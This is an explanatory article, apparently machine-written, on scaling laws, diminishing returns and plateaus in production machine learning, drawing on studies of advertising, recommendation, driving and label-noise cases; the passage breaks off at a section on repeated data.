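# Diminishing returns and plateaus in production machine learning, and why practical learning curves differ from published scaling curves

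## Learning curves, scaling laws and diminishing returns

A machine learning model is a program whose behavior comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers can usually improve it by adding training data, adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) or using more computation for training. Since about 2017, researchers at large laboratories have measured how much each of these resources reduces error, and have published curves in which error falls smoothly as the resource grows a hundredfold or a millionfold. Engineers who build a model for one product, such as an advertising system or a self-driving car, often report less regular progress. They add data for months without improvement, or the model doesn't work at all until they have collected enough, or the error falls but users don't notice. Both the published curves and the engineers' reports can be accurate.

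### The curve and its formula

A learning curve plots a model's error on unseen data against the amount of training data. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of several decades of such measurements, Viering and Loog (2021) define the curve's value at n examples as the average error over all training sets of that size that might be drawn at random, measured on new cases from the same source. A team with one dataset sees the result of only one draw, which can be far from the average.

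A training curve, which plots error against training steps within one run, is different from a learning curve, although many researchers use the second name for both. A training curve flattens when further training on a fixed dataset stops reducing error, but more data might still reduce it.

The usual formula for a learning curve is

L(x) = E + A·x^(−a)

Here L is the error, also called the loss, and x is the amount of the resource, most often the number of training examples. E is the error floor, which remains however large x becomes. The rest, A·x^(−a), is the reducible error. The constant A sets its overall size, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks. It follows a power law, meaning that multiplying x by a fixed factor always divides the reducible error by a fixed factor. A scaling law is a formula of this kind, fitted to runs of different sizes and used to predict error.

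The power law with a floor is a good default, but it doesn't always fit best. Viering and Loog found that studies comparing several formulas often favored it, but some did not. In one study of decision trees, simple formulas fit 86 learning curves well. An exponential fit best on 64 of them and the power law with a floor on 13, though fit was checked only on points that had already been observed.

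Model size and data usually grow together, so researchers also use a version with two resources:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words) for language models. B and b play the same role for data as A and a do for model size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) made this form well known, though Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, credits Rosenfeld and colleagues with an earlier version. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) still uses it, fitting the same five constants after picking the best run at each combination of N and D.

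If a team keeps its model at one size and only collects more data, the last term shrinks toward zero and the loss approaches E + A/N^a. This plateau is above the error floor, E, although the two look the same on a chart. A larger model would lower the loss further.

### What an exponent costs

Halving the reducible error requires multiplying x by a factor k such that k^(−a) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/a). That is 2^10, or 1,024, times as much data when the exponent a is 0.1, and about 10 times as much when a is 0.3.

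Suppose a classifier has a 25% error rate after training on 10,000 labeled examples and an error floor of 5%, so 20 points are reducible. If the exponent is 0.3, reaching 15% error takes about 100,000 examples, and reaching 10% takes about a million. If the exponent is 0.1, those error rates take about 10 million and 10 billion examples, which would give most companies a reason to stop labeling, whereas a team could budget for the smaller amounts.

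At an exponent of 0.1, doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples lowers the error from 25% to 23.7%. The next doubling takes 20,000 new examples instead of 10,000 and lowers the error to 22.4%, a slightly smaller gain. In general, each doubling divides the value of one further example by 2^(1+a), a little more than two, so every power law has diminishing returns from the first example on.

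When model size and data both increase, computation grows faster than either, because training a language model takes roughly 6·N·D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If both exponents were 0.3, halving both reducible terms would take about 10 times the parameters and 10 times the data, and therefore about 100 times the computation.

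### The measurements that set the pattern

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), at the research arm of the Chinese company Baidu, published the first broad survey of these curves in deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. They tested leading models for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They divided each training set into random subsets, each about twice the size of the one before, with the largest roughly 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. For each subset, they searched for the model size that did best on a common validation set, and in most cases they also searched for good training settings. The work took roughly 50 years of GPU time.

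Hestness and colleagues summed up the result in a sketch with three regions. In the first, the small data region, a model does no better than guessing. Their image models, which had to choose among 1,000 classes, got nearly everything wrong until they had about 25 images per class. In the second, the power-law region, each new example helps and the exponent gives the slope. In the third, the irreducible error region, the curve goes flat because the input doesn't fully predict the outcome or because some labels are wrong. They had confirmed this last region only on toy problems, not in any real application, but they expected most real applications to have one.

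The formula with E describes the second and third regions. It fails in the first because A·x^(−a) grows without limit as x shrinks, while the error rate of a model that is guessing cannot exceed 100%. Villalobos reviewed dozens of later papers and found the same three-part shape when researchers scaled parameters or computation. A plain power law, without a floor, fits only the second region and does not capture the transition on either side.

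The exponents differed widely between domains. The last column below is calculated from them using the arithmetic above. It refers to halving the whole error, because Hestness and colleagues fitted most of their curves without a floor.

| Domain | Error measure | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | share of images misclassified | 0.309 | about 9 times |
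| Speech recognition | character error rate | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Translation | share of tokens wrong | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Language modeling, by character | cross-entropy | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Language modeling, by word | cross-entropy | 0.066 to 0.070 | about 20,000 to 36,000 times |

Cross-entropy measures how low a probability the model assigned to the character or word that came next, so halving it is not comparable with halving the number of misclassified images. The bottom rows also extrapolate far beyond the evidence, because the largest training set for the word models was only 400 times the smallest. Still, earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, at which halving the error would take four times the data or twice the data, respectively. Nobody could explain the smaller exponents. Better architectures lowered the whole curve but did not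 change its slope.

One of their side experiments is more relevant to product work. They trained speech models of fixed size on growing amounts of audio. A model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while larger models stayed close to the overall trend for longer. The A/N^a term, which depends on model size, limited the small models while more data could still improve larger ones.

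Viering and Loog are skeptical of how much the 2017 study established. Hestness and colleagues tested no other formulas, did not analyze how well the power law fitted, and found it only after considerable tuning at each data size. This criticism doesn't dispute the measured improvements, but it weakens the claim that a power law is the right description of them. It also means that a team that doesn't retune at each data size should expect a worse curve.

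Three years later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same approach to large language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Cross-entropy loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computation. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Each law held only while nothing else was in short supply. If either model size or data stayed fixed while the other grew, returns diminished faster.

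Kaplan and colleagues fitted these laws without a lower limit on the loss and saw no bend in the curves at the largest scales they tested. They said the curves must eventually flatten, because natural language is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss to zero. Their equations also contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, where the law for computation predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed, so at least one had to fail by then. They estimated that this point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Later work revised several of the fits, and *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports a curve in the best achievable loss where Kaplan and colleagues had drawn a straight line.

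The value of the floor that both earlier papers expected is still unknown. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported that OpenAI models' loss on the company's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. The decline accelerated steeply during 2026. The models differ in design as well as scale, so these losses do not follow a single scaling law. OpenAI expects progress on this measure to look slower as the loss nears the floor, and each small gain there to matter more.

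### Why the plots look like steady progress

Scaling plots nearly always have logarithmic axes, on which each equal step multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

log(L − E) = log A − a·log x

which is a straight line with slope −a. The eye takes a straight line for steady progress. But one step to the right may mean ten times the data, and the next step ten times that, so the line stays straight while the price of each step explodes. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* makes this complaint about the plots of Kaplan and colleagues, in which the error seems to march down to very low levels without diminishing returns. The slope on the page misleads too. Across eight orders of magnitude of computation, an exponent of 0.050 lowers the loss by a factor of about 2.5, and a chart can stretch that small drop to any height its maker likes.

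Log-log plots are still useful. Viering and Loog point out that ordinary axes can hide small gains that are worth having, and that departures from a power law are easier to spot against a straight line. The straight line can help distinguish a plateau from normal slowing, but the reader has to account for the error floor E. Even when the power law holds exactly, a plot of the total error L, rather than L − E, flattens as L approaches E.

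### Two complaints under one name

In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that three leading AI companies were seeing diminishing returns from their newest models, and that an OpenAI model known internally as Orion had missed its targets. The economist Scott Sumner discussed the report in Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*. He argued that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not know ten times as much after a hundred more, and that language models should face the same problem.

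The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied in the comments that this was true but had never been news. Returns had diminished from the start, and developers had used the measured power laws to plan their models. The rumors mattered because they hinted that something had gone wrong beyond the slowdown the laws predicted. Gwern's short note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* uses the phrase only for results worse than an extrapolation of the known laws. People ordinarily use it for the predicted slowdown as well, which causes the confusion.

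The classifier from earlier shows the difference. If its team doubles the data, the law predicts that the error rate will fall from 25% to 23.7%. If the team measures 23.7% and finds that a poor return on the labeling bill, the law has held and the problem is its small exponent. If the team measures 24.9%, either the law or some condition it depends on has failed. These outcomes can be hard to tell apart in practice, because on a test set of 1,000 examples, an error rate of 25% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, as large as the predicted gain.

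Gwern also listed several ways a new model could disappoint. Training might have become unstable, or might have run normally but produced a model that predicted text less well than forecast. The developer might have used only ten times the computation of the previous generation, rather than the hundredfold increase behind earlier leaps, in which case the scaling law would predict a modest gain. Text prediction might also be on track while test scores stall, or test scores might rise while users are unimpressed, but a scaling law for loss doesn't predict test scores or users' reactions.

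Arithmetic is enough to explain the first complaint, since a product team's exponent may be small and its labels expensive. The second is harder to explain. Teams with one product often add data or parameters and find that the error falls much less than the fitted curve predicted, or does not fall at all.

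## Plateaus reported from advertising, recommendation and driving systems

Facebook's recommendation models, which help decide what each user sees, grew about twentyfold in parameters between 2019 and 2021, while their training sets grew only 2.4-fold. In *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models*, Ardalani, Wu and colleagues (2022) at Meta, Facebook's parent company, tested whether this kind of growth still improved results. They varied the size and training data of a production-level advertising model, which predicts whether a user will click on an item, over about three orders of magnitude.

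### A model with more parameters than it could use

Embedding tables account for more than 90% of such a model's parameters. They hold a list of learned numbers for each value of a category, such as each web domain a user might have visited. Ordinary network layers combine these lists with inputs such as the user's age and the time of day. Ardalani and colleagues enlarged the model in four ways: adding rows to the tables, lengthening the list in each row, widening the last layers, or widening all the layers. They trained the versions on between 5 million and 5.12 billion examples, with one pass through the data each time.

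Their error measure was normalized entropy (NE), a standard one in the advertising industry:

NE = (the model's average log loss) / (−p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p))

Log loss is cross-entropy applied to clicks, and p is the average click rate. The denominator is the loss of a model that always predicts p, so such a model has an NE of 1. Ardalani and colleagues then divided all their results by the lowest NE they had observed, which gives their best run a rescaled value of 1. They fitted the power law with a floor to these rescaled values, separately for each resource.

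| Resource | Exponent a | Floor E | State of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.97 to 0.98 | still falling |
| Computation | 0.12 to 0.15 | 0.98 | still falling |
| Parameters | 0.4 to 7.6 | 0.97 to 1 | flat |

The exponents for parameters are the largest in the table, but a large exponent brings large gains only while the error is far above its floor. With an exponent of 2, each doubling of parameters removes three quarters of the reducible error, so a few doublings remove nearly all of it, and this model was already past that point. The curve is clearly almost flat, but the exact exponents mean little, because many exponents are compatible with such a curve and the fits for parameters were looser than the others. Ardalani and colleagues concluded that adding parameters was "out of steam" for this architecture. For the same amount of computation, a larger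 model did worse than a smaller one trained on more data.

More data still helped, though slowly. If the best run has a loss of 1 and the floor is 0.98, unlimited data would lower the loss by only another 2%. At an exponent of 0.1, doubling the data would lower it by about 0.13%, and getting halfway to the floor would take about 1,000 times as much data. Later work at Meta treats a fall of 0.02% in NE as enough to affect revenue measurably, so a company with billions of users can have good reason to keep paying for more data even when the curve looks nearly flat.

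Ardalani and colleagues recommended growing the data until a better architecture came along. They warned that limits on data retention would eventually stop this growth too, and suggested recording more of the cases in which users did not click, or adding new kinds of information about each case.

### New designs and renewed gains

Meta has since reported a better architecture. In *LLaTTE*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) scaled an advertising model containing a Transformer that processes a user's past actions in order, much as a language model processes words. The actions include ad views and conversions, which are purchases or other steps an advertiser wants. NE fell by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in computation. Longer histories gave the steepest improvement, and extra layers also helped.

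The extra layers helped much less when the model was too narrow. Xiong and colleagues compared versions that differed in depth (the number of layers) and width (how many numbers represent each action). With eight layers and a width of 128, NE was 0.10% lower than the production baseline's. Doubling the width to 256 increased the reduction to 0.17%. A version with two layers and a width of 1,024 reduced NE by only 0.08%, although it used over 60% more computation than the best version. A team that tried only narrow models, or only shallow ones, could easily have concluded that its model had stopped scaling.

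The inputs also mattered. Xiong and colleagues first represented each past action only by identity codes, such as the ad's ID number. They then added semantic features, which are numerical summaries that other models produced from the ad's text and images.

| Inputs | One layer | Four layers | Gain from the extra layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity codes only | +0.06% | −0.01% | 0.07 points |
| Identity codes and semantic features | 0.00% | −0.118% | 0.118 points |

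The middle columns give the change in NE from a common reference, so lower is better. Xiong and colleagues call semantic features a prerequisite for scaling because, they argue, a model with only identity codes uses its extra capacity to memorize them. Their results support the weaker claim that semantic features increase the gain from scaling. The extra layers reduced NE about 1.7 times as much with semantic features as without, but even without them the reduction was more than three times the 0.02% that Meta considers significant.

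Conversions were the most valuable data, but using more of them didn't always help. With histories fixed at 1,000 actions, an even split between ad views and conversions worked best. Histories of only conversions raised NE by 0.105%, because conversions are rare and 1,000 of them reach far back to a time when the user may have wanted other things. Histories of only ad views were even worse.

Meta's ad-ranking system has to answer within a strict time limit, which restricts it to a few layers and about 400 past events of each type, so Meta could not use its largest model there directly. Xiong and colleagues instead ran a much larger model on separate machines, where it updates a stored summary of each user after important events, which the ranking system then looks up. About half of the larger model's gain carried over to the ranking system. In one case, a 0.14% improvement in the large model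 led to a 0.07% improvement in the ranking system, whereas they report that such transfers usually preserve only 25% to 30%. In A/B tests, the full system lowered NE by about 0.25% and increased conversions on Facebook's Feed and Reels by 4.3%.

A month later, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Kunlun*, instead attributed the missing scaling laws at Meta to inefficiency in models that combine a user's history with other information. These models used only 3% to 15% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, compared with 40% to 60% for large language models. Engineers had also enlarged all parts of the models equally, although some parts needed the capacity more. With a redesigned model, they raised utilization from 17% to 37% and doubled the rate at which NE fell as computation grew. After deployment, they reported a 1.2% improvement in "topline metrics" but did not name the metrics.

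The doubled rate has to come from the model's design rather than from better utilization, because Hou and colleagues plotted NE against the number of arithmetic operations, which does not depend on how busy the chip is. Better utilization makes each run cheaper, so a company can afford to go further along the curve, but it does not make the curve steeper. The clearest evidence for the new design is a comparison with Meta's previous one, InterFormer. At the smallest size, both beat an older baseline by 0.31%. At 30 times the computation, the new design's lead over the baseline was 0.79%, and InterFormer's was 0.50%. The input features also changed between sizes, so the two designs can be compared fairly only at the same size.

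Both 2026 papers describe their results as power laws, but the formula they fitted is

NE = c − η·log C

where C is computation and c and η are constants. Over a short range, this line is hard to tell from a power law with a small exponent, because C^(−a) is approximately 1 − a·ln C when a·ln C is small. Over a long range the two part ways. The line has no floor and eventually predicts a negative error, so it cannot indicate where the next plateau will be. Nor did the new papers refute the finding of 2022. Ardalani and colleagues had added parameters to embedding tables and simple layers, while the later teams mostly added computation for reading user histories. The earlier plateau belonged to one way of spending the money.

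### Recommendation with public data

Outsiders can't rerun Meta's experiments, but they can do a rougher check with public datasets. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems*, Abdou (2026) used 11 such datasets, each with at least 7 million interactions between users and items such as films, songs or products. Abdou tested ten combinations of software and algorithm on samples of 100,000 to 100 million interactions and scored them with NDCG@10, which is higher when the items a user chose appear near the top of the ten recommendations.

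Scores usually kept rising with more data, and Abdou found no general saturation point. For about 75% of the combinations of dataset and algorithm, the largest sample gave the best score. On the film datasets MovieLens and Netflix, the best scores rose to about 0.25 and 0.22. The main exceptions were the music dataset Last.fm, the shopping datasets Alibaba-iFashion and Amazon, and one implementation of the BPR algorithm. On Last.fm, no method scored above about 0.005, even with 100 million interactions. Abdou suspects that unusual feedback data explains some of these exceptions, and that settings chosen to keep running times short explain others.

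Many individual curves can be flat even when there is "no general saturation". Abdou measured the slope over the last stretch of each curve that had enough points. The lower quartile of these slopes was about zero, so roughly one in four of those curves was flat or falling at the end. Abdou also rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1, so a rise from 0.200 to 0.201 looks the same as a rise from 0.1 to 0.2. The comparison can therefore show whether scores were still rising, but not whether the rise was worth the data. Even so, public and private evidence both indicate that more data usually still helps in recommendation.

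### Better predictions without a better product

All the curves so far show offline metrics, but companies care more about online ones. Meta's most recent figures show that the two can be only loosely connected. *Data-Efficient Scaling-Law Discovery for Recommendation Systems via Coupled Hyperparameter Scaling* (Landy, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated method for deciding how to enlarge each of Meta's many advertising models. In a first round, 11 models improved by an average of 0.66% offline, and the company's main business metrics rose by 0.07%. In a second round, 23 models improved by an average of 0.67%, and the metrics rose by 0.29%. The second round included about twice as many models and had almost the same average offline gain, but the business gain was about four times as large. The average offline gain could not have predicted this difference, which may be partly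 due to some models handling far more traffic than others.

By 2018, the travel site Booking.com had built hundreds of models and tested all of them in randomized experiments. Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi (2018) report in *Learning to Match* that new models often beat a successful older one on offline metrics but then have no effect on the business. They highlight three causes.

One of Booking.com's models predicts, while a customer is still browsing, whether that customer will make a special request. The company learns the answer only for people who go on to book, so the offline test covers only bookers, while the live model makes predictions for all customers. Because of this selection bias, an improvement measured offline may not carry over to customers who don't book.

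The second cause is that models make the same predictions more often as they improve. Replacing one model with another can affect only those visitors for whom their predictions differ. Mavridis and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no prediction that an old model gets right 80% of the time and a new one 90% of the time. If the models never make the same mistake, the new one corrects the old one's errors in 20% of cases and makes its own in another 10%, so their predictions differ in 30% of cases, which is the maximum. In practice they share many mistakes and differ less often. If the accuracies are p and q, with q the higher, the share of cases in which the predictions differ lies between q − p and (1 − p) + (1 − q), and both limits shrink as the models approach perfection.

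Suppose that the old model is right for 95% of visitors and the new one for 96%, and that they disagree on 3%. Among 100,000 visitors, they disagree on 3,000, of which the new model is right for 2,000 and the old one for 1,000. Suppose also that a visitor books with a probability of 6% when the site guesses right and 5% when it guesses wrong. The new model then adds 10 bookings to about 5,950.

An A/B test with 100,000 visitors in each group could not detect this gain, because chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by about 100 bookings. Booking.com reduces the noise by counting only visitors on whom the models disagree. In this example, that reduces the typical chance difference to about 18 bookings, which is still larger than the gain. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 2.4 million visitors in each group,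 of whom about 73,000 would count. A smaller company might never have enough visitors to find out whether its new model was better.

The third cause is that a model's usefulness can depend only weakly on its accuracy. Booking.com has a model that predicts whether a visitor is planning a family trip, so that the site can remind parents to enter the number of children. Most of the value comes from the reminder itself. Once the model is accurate enough to send it to roughly the right people, further accuracy adds little, and Mavridis and colleagues say this discourages teams from improving such models.

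These problems are milder in some products than others. Two models that rank hundreds of hotels will nearly always produce different lists, although the top few places tend to change less. A model that serves many features of a site also has more chances to make a difference. Running any model can also slow the page, which may drive visitors away. To separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the model's output, Booking.com sometimes adds a third group of visitors, for whom the site runs the new model but ignores the result.

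*Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) reviewed published field tests and found that the most accurate model offline usually did not do best with real users. It cites eight studies with this result and three in which offline tests did predict the outcome. Netflix's researchers wrote that offline experiments were not "as highly predictive of A/B test outcomes as we would like." At Google News, a new method increased clicks on recommended articles by about 30% among relatively active readers, but it drew those clicks from other parts of the page, and total clicks did not rise. On another news site, a better algorithm raised the click rate by 35%, while moving and resizing the box that held the recommendations raised it by 100%.

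An online metric can rise when a product gets worse, just as an offline curve can stay flat when it improves. During one test, a bug made search results on Microsoft's Bing much worse, and searches per user went up because people had to search again to find what they wanted. Jannach and Jugovac mention this as an extreme case of a short-term measure moving against a long-term goal.

Offline metrics appear more useful in simulations. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) tested eleven recommendation methods in six artificial environments with simulated users. They scored each method on a stored dataset, then let it make recommendations over many rounds, retraining it on the ratings it received. Methods with better offline scores generally earned higher ratings in all six environments, but beyond a certain point, further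 offline gains brought smaller and smaller increases in ratings.

The simulations also showed effects that no stored dataset could contain. Recommending the most popular items to everyone was no better than random choice when users' tastes stayed fixed, but it did much better when repeated exposure could change their tastes, because it pushed users toward the topics it was already recommending. Another method was barely better than random at first but caught up with the best ones after learning from responses to its own recommendations.

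Krauth and colleagues tested offline metrics under easier conditions than real life. They drew the stored ratings at random, which removes the selection bias that Booking.com describes. Their eleven methods also ranged from random guessing to one that knew the users' true preferences, and almost any sensible metric can rank methods that different. A company usually has to choose between two good models that perform similarly, and Krauth and colleagues found that offline gains mattered least in that range. On this reading, the field tests and the simulations are compatible, because offline metrics can identify a bad recommender but are much less reliable for deciding whether a small improvement will matter.

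### Driving on recordings and in simulators

Driving models have the same problem in a more dangerous setting. In an open-loop test, the model is given a recorded situation and plans a path, and the error is the distance between this path and the one the human driver took. The plan doesn't affect the model's next input. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the plan, so a small steering mistake changes the car's position and all the model's later inputs, and mistakes can build up.

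In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and partner institutes. They trained models to imitate human drivers, using from 10,000 recorded demonstrations up to 4 million, or about 30,000 hours of driving. Open-loop error followed a power law with an exponent of 0.188, so 400 times the data cut the error to about a third.

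The closed-loop results did not follow a power law. Zheng and colleagues scored the models on safety, comfort, obedience to traffic rules, efficiency and navigation in simulated versions of real scenes. Efficiency and navigation improved steadily with more data. Obedience to traffic rules improved unevenly, which the researchers attributed partly to a training method that rewards a model for copying paths but not for obeying the rules. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly after a point somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The researchers guess that once a model's path is close to the human one, the remaining differences rarely matter for safety.

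The mismatch between the open-loop and closed-loop results is weaker evidence than it appears. Zheng and colleagues used 1,300 demonstrations for the open-loop test but only 100 for the closed-loop test, and they acknowledge that the test conditions were not fully matched. They also compared an error on a logarithmic axis with a score on a linear one. Even if the number of failures follows a power law, the score may not appear to.

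Their results on rare situations are more useful to a team that has hit a plateau. They picked two uncommon maneuvers that the model handled badly and added examples of them while keeping the total amount of data constant. For one maneuver, going from 643 to 2,569 examples reduced the open-loop error by 22.8%. According to their power law, the same reduction in the overall average would take about four times the whole dataset, which at this stage of the work meant 6 million more demonstrations instead of about 1,900. The 1,900 examples would not replace the 6 million, because they reduce the error on one known weakness and not the average over all driving.

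Later work found more regular behavior in closed-loop tests. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simpler models on up to about 80,000 nine-second scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. Some models learned by imitating human drivers, and others by trial and error in the simulator (reinforcement learning). For both kinds, collisions, departures from the road and failures to progress toward the goal fell along curved power laws as the number of scenes grew. Jeon and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Baniodeh and colleagues that found closer agreement between open-loop and closed-loop metrics than Zheng and colleagues had, so the mismatch reported in 2024 does not hold for driving models in general.

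The imitation models approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes, or roughly 50 hours of driving. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, safety gains began to slow at 1,500 hours or more. These studies used different models, inputs and simulators, and Jeon and colleagues left out scenes with traffic lights. The amount of data at which progress slows therefore depends on the whole setup and is weak evidence about driving in general.

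Jeon and colleagues then looked for problems that the good average scores did not show. They tried to decode each model's predictions of where nearby vehicles would go from its internal activity. With more training data, models became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions they still registered the dangerous vehicle too late. When the researchers removed other vehicles from a scene, which should have made driving easier, the models drove worse. The average collision rate had improved with scale mainly because most driving is uneventful.

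### Results that companies don't publish

Nearly all the company evidence above comes from systems that succeeded. Landy and colleagues say their figures cover only completed projects whose models went into service. Xiong and colleagues and Hou and colleagues each announce a system that Meta had deployed. Ardalani and colleagues, who had no new product to present, are unusual in reporting a plateau.

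For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers who run machine learning systems at different companies, working on products including chatbots, self-driving cars and financial services. The engineers experiment constantly and produce many versions of each model, but only a small fraction reach users. Many of the engineers release a new version in stages to a growing share of users, and can stop the release at any stage.

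This filter biases the published record in two ways. Versions that brought no gain mostly go unpublished, so plateaus are probably more common than the literature suggests. Published gains are also likely to be somewhat too high. If a company launches only models that do well in an A/B test, some of them will have done well partly by luck, which inflates their measured effect. The 4.3% rise in conversions that Xiong and colleagues report may be accurate, and they observed gains in several large tests. But readers see the result because it was good enough to publish, and they can't know how many other attempts at Meta brought no gain.

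## Why a curve flattens and how to find the cause

Engineers who hit a plateau can buy more data, enlarge the model, correct the labels or look for a bug, but most of these waste money if they don't address the cause. At least six things can flatten a curve: another resource that stays fixed, noise in labels or outcomes, repeated data, training data that doesn't match the goal, a model that cannot express the pattern, and faults in training or code.

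### Another resource that stays fixed

A curve can flatten even when nothing has gone wrong. Take the two-resource formula with illustrative constants:

L = 1.7 + 400/N^0.34 + 400/D^0.28

If a team keeps its model at a billion parameters (N = 10^9), the middle term stays at about 0.35, so no amount of data can bring the loss below about 2.05.

| Training tokens D | Loss with 10^9 parameters | Loss with 10^10 parameters |
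|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 2.68 | 2.49 |
| 10^11 | 2.38 | 2.19 |
| 10^12 | 2.22 | 2.03 |
| unlimited | 2.05 | 1.86 |

For the smaller model, the first tenfold increase in data lowers the loss by 0.30, the second by 0.16 and the third by only 0.08. The team sees a plateau even though the law holds exactly. At 10^12 tokens, the team would do better to multiply the parameters by ten, which lowers the loss by 0.19 instead of 0.08 for the same extra computation. At 10^10 tokens, more data is the better choice because it lowers the loss by 0.30, compared with 0.19 for more parameters.

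*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) measured how the error of probes changes with the number of training labels. Probes are simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. Across seven models from the Qwen2.5 family, error started at 50%, the rate for guessing, and leveled off at a floor that depended on the size of the language model. Probes on the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to the floor. Probes on the largest, which has 72 billion, needed only 240, and their floor was lower.

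### Noise in the input

Some error remains because the input doesn't fully determine the answer. In *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction*, Klug and Heckel (2023) trained networks to remove artificial noise from photographs on 100 to 100,000 images, choosing the best network size for each number of images. Quality rose steadily up to about 6,000 images and then much more slowly. Their fitted slopes imply that a tenfold increase in images cut the mean squared error by about 8% before that point and about 3% after it. When they reconstructed brain images from incomplete MRI scans, improvement slowed in the same way after about 2,500 images.

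Klug and Heckel explain the slowdown with a simplified model of denoising. The reducible error comes from an imperfect estimate of what clean images look like, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training images. The error floor comes from the noise. If the clean signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance σ², even the best linear method has an error of σ²/(1 + σ²).

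Neither the size of the main network, a U-Net, nor the source of the images explained the plateau. Enlarging the network did not help at 10,000 or 30,000 images, and a more varied set of 10,000 images gave almost the same quality (32.24 decibels instead of 32.25).

The U-Net's curve flattened partly because its design limited what it could learn. SwinIR, a newer network based on the Transformer, did better on the same images, so the U-Net must have slowed down before it reached any limit set by noise alone. At its later rate of progress, the U-Net would need about 150 million images to match the best SwinIR. Noise may still explain why both networks slowed at similar points.

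### Wrong labels

Random mistakes in training labels tend to cancel out, so they slow learning but don't limit how far the error can eventually fall. For a task with two classes, *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) derives that flipping a share η of the labels at random is equivalent to shrinking the dataset from D examples to D·(1 − 2η)². If 10% of the labels are wrong, the dataset is equivalent to a correctly labeled one 64% of its size, and if 40% are wrong, 4% of its size. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), networks trained on enough examples still recognized over 90% of handwritten digits when their training labels were only slightly more reliable than chance.

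Random mistakes in the test labels set a floor on measured error, because no model can predict them. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) finds that noisy outcomes do not change the exponent of the power law.

Systematic mistakes in training labels are harder to overcome, because more data of the same kind repeats them. In word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, the best systems scored between about 79% and 83% on the standard English test for years. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) traced this plateau to its causes, first by rescoring the same predictions against corrected test labels. GPT-5.5's score rose from 85.4% to 95.6%, but the score of ConSeC, one of the older systems, rose only from 81.8% to 84.9%. Wrong test labels had hidden much of GPT-5.5's ability, but they explained little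 of the older systems' plateau.

The researchers then had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 training examples, and its labels differed from the originals on 21% of them. They retrained the older systems on the new labels without changing anything else, and also built a modernized version of one system, BEM. The table gives accuracy on the original, human-written test labels.

| System | Original training labels | New training labels |
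|---|---|---|
| BEM, 2020 design | 77.7% | 81.1% |
| Modernized design | 80.8% | 83.6% |

Better labels and a better design each added about three points, and together they added six. The retrained systems also agreed more often with human labels that GPT-5.5 had no part in writing, so they were not simply copying GPT-5.5's labeling patterns. The original training labels were biased toward each word's most common sense. After retraining, the three older systems gained 12 to 18 points on words used in a less common sense and lost up to about 3 points on the rest.

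Systematic label mistakes can also make a curve rise too far. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that about 10.5% of the labels in this benchmark of scanned documents are wrong, yet one model scores 98.8%. To score that high, the model must reproduce most of the wrong labels in the test set, which it could have learned from similar mistakes in the training set.

Faulty automatic tests have the same effect as wrong labels. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including many tests that rejected correct solutions. These flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so scoring much above 84% legitimately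 would be hard. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because it had seen related material in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

### Repeated data

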